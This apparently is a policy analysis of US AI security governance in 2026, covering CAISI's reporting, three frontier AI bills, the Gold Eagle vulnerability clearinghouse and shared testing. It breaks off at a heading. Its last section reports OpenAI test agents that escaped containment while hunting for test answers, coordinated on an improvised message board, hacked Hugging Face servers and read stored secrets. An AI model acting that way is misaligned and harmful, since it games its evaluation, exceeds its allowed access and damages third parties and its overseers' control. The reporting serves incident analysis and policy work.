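A legal duty to report to Congress would have been the most useful remedy for the June halt in publishing. The law could require CAISI to report every year on how many models it tested, which serious flaws it found and whether developers fixed them, with a classified annex for anything dangerous. Officials could then have stopped the reporting completely only by breaking the law or getting Congress to change it. Senator Budd would not have had to rely on press reports to learn that the agency had stopped publishing. A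 reporting duty does not guarantee good reports, but it is cheap, and Congress could impose it without settling how independent the director should be.

### Who listens to the results?

In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and that officials had briefed Fall on what it could do. The evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among officials, advisers and business leaders close to Trump. A tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards apparently triggered it, according to Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by a legal policy institute that is highly critical of the administration.

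More money would not fix this, because CAISI could have run ten times as many tests and still lost the argument to people with easier access to the president. Making its advice binding would go too far, because a model's score on hacking tests does not determine how to weigh its danger against its benefit to defenders. A better rule would require officials to get CAISI's assessment before restricting a model and to explain any disagreement to Congress.

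The agencies that Trump put in charge of classified benchmarks also have capacity problems. The Brennan Center wrote in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that its latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million. The NSA had avoided steep cuts but lost leaders in a purge the year before. The Treasury knows banking security well but has little experience with frontier AI. The executive order gave these agencies new work but did not specify how they would staff it.

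Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous. Transformer describes discussions about the departments of Energy, State and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Energy looks like the best fit because it has national security expertise and supercomputers, but it also has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so CAISI would exchange one conflict of interest for another. The military is a major customer for the models, and State has the least to offer a testing body. A move would also take up the time of an agency that has already lost two directors this year.

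### Money for CAISI

The most modest proposal in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June. It would write CAISI into law and, according to Transformer, would also authorise $20 million and order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

Lawmakers tried to raise the sum, but a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI seems to receive. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Democrats objected to how broadly it would have overridden state laws.

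Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and a separate appropriation has to provide it. The smaller bill would make CAISI more stable and help it recruit, but $20 million would be only a third more than it has now, and developers could still refuse its requests.

### Three bills on frontier AI

The larger proposals would create new duties for developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

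| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| Government evaluators inside companies | No | No | Yes, before internal or external use of a model |
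| Power to block | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval before release | Commerce secretary can block a release; emergency powers start almost at once |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, released 2 December |

None of the three bills is law. Any that Congress has not passed by the end of the current session in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

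#### FRONTIER

The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had Republican support. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

The July bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This threshold is simpler than the NSA's secret one because a developer can work out whether the law applies before anyone tests the model. However, it is based on the amount of computing used in training, so it could miss a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking.

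FRONTIER would ease the government's shortage of testers by leaving most of the testing to private organisations. The organisation Fathom supports the bill, and its head, Andrew Freedman, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" will work instead.

Competition among verifiers could make tests better or more lenient. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier known for finding problems may lose clients. The regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers to companies or checking a sample of their work, but it would need its own experts to do that. FRONTIER would therefore reduce the number of testers the government needs, but the government would still need some very good ones.

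The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a private market for assessments is needed yet. Commenting on one proposed framework, it notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building an industry of assessors from nothing. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous tests. Private assessors become more useful if the law covers many more companies or requires lengthy audits of each one.

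#### MONITOR

MONITOR would stop developers from ignoring a tester by requiring them to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does in practice. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies". His bill relies on outside verifiers to do the testing.

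A licensing system needs the most reliable capacity because every model must pass through it. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that any required test before release matters only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. An understaffed regulator would either delay releases, including those that defenders need, or approve models it had not properly examined. MONITOR would give the government a clear right to refuse approval, but Congress would still have to pay for enough staff to judge when to use it.

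#### SAFE

The SAFE AI Act draft does the most to build the government's own knowledge. Evaluators inside a company could see a model before staff started using it, when outside testers may not know it exists. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers could face civil penalties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". The administration's September accord takes the opposite approach.

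The draft would also let CAISI make companies set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, and keep to them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The change would turn CAISI from a small testing body into a powerful regulator, and companies might become less open with its staff, who now depend on voluntary cooperation for much of their access.

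SAFE would need the most government employees. METR used about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff for its autumn investigation at Anthropic. Similar teams at five companies would take about a dozen people, and METR was studying only how far AI was speeding up research. Testing each model for hacking, biology and loss of control would take many more. These evaluators would also work every day alongside staff of companies that might offer them better salaries, so rules on owning shares and taking future jobs would matter more under the draft.

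Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. The delay would allow time for recruitment, but if the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling in length every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, they would be about 14 times longer by then. The emergency powers would cover part of this period, but officials need good tests to recognise an emergency.

The bills also differ on who should set the standards. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked for binding government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. SAFE comes closest to this. An audit under FRONTIER could reveal a great deal about a model, but there would be no federal safety standard to judge the model against.

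### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

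The waiting period would give testers time, which is one of the things they lack most. METR's investigation at Anthropic took just over eleven weeks, so it would have fitted into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Unlike the administration's review, the wait would limit the developer's internal use of its model, which is now a source of some of the danger. The plan alone would not give the government the money or staff to use the waiting period well.

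David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was the White House AI czar until March, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large AI companies can afford lawyers, auditors and secure offices for government evaluators more easily than start-ups can. They may also favour rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

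Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives this charge some support. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Companies could have paid their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

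The charge fits the November plan less well. A wait before using a much stronger model would most hurt the company with the strongest model, and would give its rivals time to catch up. A company that only wanted to avoid control would also be unlikely to want the government to have power over training. Still, the effect on smaller companies depends on details such as which models the law covers and who pays for the evaluators. A law that applied only to the few most capable models, paid evaluators from public funds and let the government choose them would answer most of Sacks's objection.

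Sacks reportedly influenced the existing rules too. According to the Brennan Center, media reports said he helped persuade Trump to hold back the June executive order, and dropped his opposition once the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. Investors can gain from weak rules and leading labs from burdensome ones, so Congress should not let either group decide how much time testers get.

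## How does a shared clearinghouse for software flaws work?

A *clearinghouse* for software flaws collects vulnerability reports, checks and ranks them, and coordinates repairs. The US government launched one, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026, after AI models began finding flaws faster than people could check and fix them.

### More flaws than people can fix

The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

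Version 150 of Mozilla's Firefox browser included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. "High" means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla generally doesn't check whether an attack would work, because it prefers to spend the time on repairs. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

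The other widely repeated figure, from Anthropic's May update, is that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company scanned more than fifty of its code repositories but gives no totals, so outsiders can't break down the 2,000 as they can Mozilla's 271.

Mozilla and Cloudflare were mostly searching code that their own staff could fix. Open-source software is harder, because the finder usually has to persuade someone else, often a volunteer, to do the repair. Anthropic has used its models to search open-source projects too, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what happened to the results. These are the totals for 2 November:

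| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages don't form a simple sequence. Some maintainers had asked for this. Even so, only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch. Many confirmed flaws hadn't reached a maintainer because Anthropic and its security firms lacked the capacity to report them.

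In May, Anthropic explained the low patch rate by saying that most reports were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, that it probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. By November, the 90 days had passed for reports from the spring, so the first explanation no longer applied to them.

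Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy with a public ledger of *hashes*. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing the document changes the string. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding first and the details later, so anyone can confirm that it didn't rewrite the finding in between. Until the details appear, though, a hash gives no evidence that the flaw is real.

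### One report from start to finish

Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to search an open-source encryption library for flaws. The model finds one like the flaw Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a library used in billions of devices. That flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The team reports its finding to a clearinghouse.

**Intake.** The bank describes the flaw and the affected version, ideally with code that triggers it, and the clearinghouse logs the report. Too many bad reports can make a good one hard to find and drive away the best reporters. One experienced researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) no longer expected to send high-quality work to certain reward programmes, because the people running them couldn't tell him from someone with no credibility.

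A clearinghouse removes duplicate reports, since people with similar models may well find the same flaw. Software or an analyst groups reports that share a cause, so the maintainer gets one report instead of ten. If the grouping is too loose, two different flaws become one record and the maintainer repairs only one of them. If it is too strict, the maintainer does the same work twice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, mainly because many findings Anthropic had reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

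An analyst validates a reported flaw by reproducing it and checking whether an attacker could reach it. AI can do some of this work. Cloudflare has a second AI agent try to disprove each finding, and another trace whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code. The outside firms Anthropic used confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so maintainers can still receive many reports they don't need.

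**Ranking.** Analysts decide which flaws are most urgent based on the possible damage, how many systems use the software and whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A model's own rating is only a rough guide. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had rated them.

The coordinator tells the maintainer about the flaw privately, to give defenders a head start. By convention, the finder publishes after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. The maintainer may have abandoned the project or may not reply. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* provides for bringing in an outside coordinator if the maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days.

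To **patch** a flaw, the maintainer writes and tests a repair. Anthropic reported in May that a high or critical bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. AI can draft patches, but Cloudflare found that a few of its AI-written patches fixed the original bug and quietly broke something else. Some security teams now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw's publication, but Cloudflare points out that a team whose tests take a day can't do this without skipping them.

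**Distribution.** The maintainer releases a new version, usually with a public notice. Developers who built the library into their own products then have to update those products. Many organisations don't know which libraries their software contains, so they may not realise the notice concerns them.

**Installation.** The bank, and everyone else who uses the library, has to install the update. The security company Mandiant said in March that working attacks appeared an average of seven days before patches, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. Operators of specialised industrial equipment sometimes can't install a patch and have to block access to the flaw instead. A clearinghouse can advise them, but it can't directly see which machines remain exposed.

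Good software design reduces the harm when the last steps are slow. Mozilla had changed Firefox to block a whole class of attack, and its logs later showed AI models repeatedly trying such attacks and failing. Cloudflare likewise recommends building software so that a flaw in one part doesn't give an attacker access to the rest.

Anthropic's deadlines will become much shorter for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It aims to publish details of high and critical flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The argument for shorter deadlines is that attackers with similar models may find the same flaw, so a long period of secrecy is less useful to defenders. But volunteer maintainers won't have more time to write patches, and publishing an unpatched flaw also helps attackers.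 Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of flaws. If it keeps this promise, the agreed pace will matter as much as the deadline.

### A hypothetical backlog

A team that can validate 20 reports a week would need 100 weeks, or almost two years, to validate a batch the size of Cloudflare's, which had 2,000 flaws. The 400 severe ones alone would take 20 weeks.

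The 20-week figure holds only if the team knows which 400 reports are severe before it starts. If the team checked reports in random order, it would reach only about 80 of the severe ones in 20 weeks and would probably find the last near the end of the second year. With a ranking as accurate as Mythos Preview's, the team would have to check about 640 reports to confirm 400 severe flaws, which would take 32 weeks, provided the model hadn't rated any severe flaw too low.

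Removing duplicates also saves time. If a quarter of the 2,000 reports were duplicates and software could reliably discard them, the job would take 75 weeks instead of 100.

These measures are not enough if reports keep arriving faster than the team can process them. At 30 new reports a week, the queue would grow by 520 a year. Doubling the team would clear the queue, but maintainers would then receive up to twice as many confirmed flaws each week.

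### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form the clearinghouse. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle is part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

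Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that groups don't search the same software without knowing it. It also finds and validates vulnerabilities, sets priorities for repairs, and helps distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

The White House announcement mentions open-source partners and infrastructure companies but names none of them. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* confirms that WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, is involved. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expected to join.

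In a fact sheet on 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly, as "a software capability" for taking in AI-enabled reports, validating them and removing duplicates. The government was still introducing it to possible users in September. APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) reports that the Federal Transit Administration urged public transport agencies to read about it.

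By early December there were no public figures for how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many it had confirmed or how many had led to a patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, had told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government should record a baseline straight away, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful baseline would be the usual time from report to patch, measured separately for commercial and volunteer-run software. A count of reports received would be less useful because it could rise simply from people sending more bad ones.

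### Gold Eagle and the older systems

The United States already had several systems for handling vulnerabilities, and most of them do a different job from Gold Eagle.

| System | Who runs it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Sorts large numbers of AI-enabled reports and helps coordinate repairs |
| VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment) | Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute | Lets finders, developers and coordinators work on a reported flaw; CISA's main disclosure tool |
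| CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | MITRE, a federally funded nonprofit | Gives known flaws a standard identifier |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST | Adds details such as severity scores to CVE entries |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog | CISA | Lists flaws that attackers have already used |

Gold Eagle overlaps most with VINCE, and published accounts differ on how the two fit together. The law firm Steptoe wrote in July that people submit reports to VINCE, which refers the reports to Gold Eagle for sorting. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle disclosing flaws through VINCE and quotes CISA's advice to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. A researcher with one flaw can probably report it as before, while Gold Eagle is intended for companies with hundreds of AI-generated findings.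 Separate channels exist for reporting attacks in progress.

The CVE list matters mostly when defenders need a common name for a flaw they have to fix. Almost every security product relies on it, but a panel of security leaders from technology companies called the system "weirdly fragile" at a conference this year, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026). They blamed AI-driven threats, old infrastructure and political fights over funding.

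Counting CVE entries is a poor way to measure how many flaws AI has found. Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it had found internally in Firefox 150 under three CVE identifiers. In open-source software, Anthropic's 5,087 reported findings had led to only 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub by November, and some findings had both. Maintainers sometimes publish a fix without any notice, so an organisation that updates only when it sees a new CVE entry will miss some fixes.

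### Nobody has to fix anything

The most common criticism of Gold Eagle is that it can't order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism. CISA has more authority over civilian federal agencies. The June order instructed CISA to issue binding directives, and CISA has since told those agencies to prioritize the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit. Such directives generally don't apply to private companies.

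A legal requirement to fix flaws would help most with a large vendor that has the staff but would rather work on new features. It would do little for an overworked volunteer, who might abandon the project in response to a legal demand. Even without new powers, Gold Eagle could put some pressure on vendors by publishing flaws after a fixed deadline, as private finders do. The agencies haven't announced such a deadline.

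Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government did not need to step in because the private sector was "doing a great job". Anthropic's figures support him on finding flaws, but much less on getting them fixed. The private sector has started several coordination hubs of its own, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement such efforts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. With more hubs, the same flaw is more likely to reach a maintainer by several routes, so the hubs will have to compare reports, which requires sharing secrets.

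Stamos also argues that Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities, and that the government should rebuild CISA's staff and relationships before creating anything new. Moussouris objects specifically to the Treasury's leadership, since researchers and maintainers know CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team but have no history with the Treasury. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, which weakens this objection, but the staff cuts at CISA make it harder to dismiss. One reason for choosing the Treasury is that large banks were among the first to use Mythos Preview.

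### Too few people to do the repairs

The shortage of maintainers is the most serious problem, because better sorting alone can't solve it. Big companies can move engineers onto repairs, as Mozilla did. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code.

Gold Eagle could save maintainers a lot of time by filtering out false and duplicate reports. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the worry about false reports is a little out of date, because organisations have learned to use the new models better. If Lorenc is right, Gold Eagle would do more good by supplying tested patches and telling users about them. Its experts could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions that developers no longer support.

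The clearinghouse may be short of people too. Moussouris says the coordination centre behind VINCE doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero, a spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach the centre. That could ease the shortage, but people would still have to deal with developers who dispute a finding or don't reply.

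The June order seeks funding for finding software flaws, but repairs need it more. It told the White House budget office to look for grants that could support "advanced AI vulnerability detection". It also expanded a federal hiring programme for security specialists, but offered open-source maintainers no money for repairs. Finding more flaws without fixing more would lengthen the queue of unrepaired ones. Anthropic has at least begun to support maintainers through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps them process bug reports.

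### A store of unpatched flaws

A database of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy or criminal. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot", since breaking into one system would be easier than breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies. SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration hadn't explained how it would protect the data.

Lorenc expects most finders to keep going to the developer first and to use the clearinghouse only when a flaw needs national coordination. That would make the clearinghouse's records less dangerous, but also less useful for spotting duplicates. The danger already exists without Gold Eagle, because Anthropic and its security firms hold thousands of unpatched findings. A sensible design would keep the code that exploits a flaw separate from the basic record, restrict access to the people working on that flaw and delete the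 dangerous details after the repair. A clearinghouse can detect many duplicates by comparing the affected file and the type of bug, without storing a working attack.

### The fear of being sued

Companies may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw in their own product, especially before they have a fix. A customer could later use the report as evidence that the company knew about the danger, or a regulator could open an investigation. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO that the government had given little detail about what protection companies would get. Barney wants the law changed to protect companies that report their own flaws.

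The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and limits how regulators can use that information. But in early September, Wiley's lawyers warned that the act was due to expire at the end of the month. They also advised companies that weren't sure the act fully covered Gold Eagle to look for other protection, such as contract terms.

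Protection for companies that report flaws should be narrow. A company that reports a flaw promptly and fixes it deserves some assurance that the report itself won't be used against it. Broad immunity would also protect a company that reports a flaw and then leaves customers exposed for a year, removing one of the few existing pressures to make repairs.

### Could the NSA keep the best flaws?

The Treasury must consult the NSA about the clearinghouse. The NSA could use unrepaired flaws in its own spying, but it also has a legitimate role because it knows which flaws foreign attackers are looking for. The day after Gold Eagle launched, the NSA joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in publishing guidance on disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

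US agencies already have a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The government published its charter in 2017. The June order doesn't mention this process or forbid agencies to use the clearinghouse's reports for their own operations. The launch announcement doesn't address whether agencies may use the reports that way.

The NSA would find it hard to suppress a flaw that an outsider has reported, because the finder could go directly to the maintainer or publish it. The agency could still exploit the flaw before it was patched, and a slow clearinghouse would give it more time. The risk of suppression is greater for flaws that the clearinghouse discovers itself, since perhaps no outsider knows about them. The government could reduce that risk by requiring Gold Eagle to notify the maintainer of every confirmed flaw within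 a fixed number of days, and by having an inspector general check the records for exceptions.

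## How can governments, companies and research centres test and respond together?

Governments, companies and research centres can share resources for testing AI models before an attack, and information once one has begun. They have made more progress on testing than on responding. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's network, for example, the two companies worked out what had happened mainly by contacting each other directly.

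### Sharing the means of testing

Software is the easiest thing to share. UK AISI released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, as open source in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them (including any tools the model may use) and a method of scoring. A university can therefore swap in a new model without changing the rest of the test. METR has adopted Inspect in place of its own software. A companion package lets testers describe hacking exercises in a standard format.

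Results are easier to compare when testers use the same software, provided they also agree on settings such as the token limit. But a bug in shared scoring code makes everyone's results wrong in the same way. If the code is open, many people can at least look for such bugs.

Cyber ranges are harder to share because someone has to host them, reset them after each run and keep the attacks inside. CAISI and UK AISI used the same 32-step range to test Kimi K3, and the US Defense Department has long run a National Cyber Range for its own exercises. On a civilian range, staff from hospitals and utilities could practise against the same models that testers want to measure. This would add the human defenders that current tests lack, but it would also make results harder to compare.

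The host could run visitors' AI agents itself and never give out a copy of the range. NIST's AITE platform already protects its hidden test sets this way.

Some research needs both intelligence agencies and universities. The UK launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial government funding, to study attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. Its partners include GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford. Academics work on problems that matter to the agencies, which gain skills they may not have in-house.

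Public computing helps most with open-weight models, which a university can run on a public supercomputer. Britain's AI Research Resource includes such machines, and UK AISI has had priority access to them. Closed models run on their developers' servers, so researchers need money or credits to use them. At AISI's estimate of $85 for a long run on the range, ten attempts with each of 20 models would cost $17,000. A large university could afford that once, but might struggle to repeat it every few months. The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024, offers researchers computing time and donated access to companies' models.

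The main American proposals would extend these arrangements. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in secure testbeds, and for CAISI to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they had learned about evaluations. The TEST AI Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2023, would have NIST and the Energy Department develop a shared testbed. The meetings would cost little, but a testbed for hacking would need permanent staff, partly because the models being tested are hard to contain, as this summer's accidents showed.

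### Two American plans for sharing warnings

In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a voluntary guide for companies that develop, supply or use AI. CISA prepared it with industry after two exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an imaginary AI incident. The playbook has checklists of what to report and explains how CISA would analyse and share the information. Companies can label each item to show how widely CISA may share it.

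Six months later, the AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Many industries already have an ISAC, a membership body that passes warnings between organisations, such as WaterISAC, which takes part in Gold Eagle. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI version with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, and would circulate intelligence about AI security threats to critical infrastructure.

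Companies could use the playbook immediately because it tells them how to contact an existing agency, CISA. But it depends on CISA having enough people to analyse the reports, which staff cuts have made less likely. A center would give companies a permanent place to exchange warnings, and its members would know one another before an emergency. However, it would take much longer to build, and it is hard to tell from outside how far the department has got.

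The July incident was a real test of these plans, but neither plan played a visible part in the response. The main partners OpenAI names in its technical report of 26 August are all companies or nonprofits, though it may also have briefed officials privately. The government knew about the incident, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and by 23 July the White House was monitoring it, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. But private organisations did the publicly known technical work.

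In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, announced their own agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. There is no public sign that OpenAI used the agreement before going public. Anthropic began searching its own records only in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had reduced their cyber safeguards, as testers usually do, and meant to keep the models off the open internet. The models got onto the internet while looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

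OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together show who learned what:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | One internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
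| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and took it offline | OpenAI's responders; the maker of the software learned of the flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's network | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | OpenAI did not yet suspect its agents |
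| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the companies compared evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | The public |

OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the attack. The warnings reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, but according to OpenAI's report, they did not grasp the full significance of the message board in early July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at that point without any outside body. A duty to report near-misses could still have helped, because someone would have had to write down what had happened and decide how serious it was.

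OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, but the agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle can speed up repairs, but in this case information about how the agents were behaving would have helped OpenAI.

OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days from the start of the attack to establish that they were both investigating it. They had spoken on 17 July, but each was then looking into what seemed to be a separate problem. When they compared technical evidence on 20 July, they quickly found the connection. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

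A trusted channel for sharing such evidence might have revealed the connection on 16 July, if Hugging Face had found the server's name by then. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already contained the intrusion, but it could have protected OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

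### Defenders locked out of the best models

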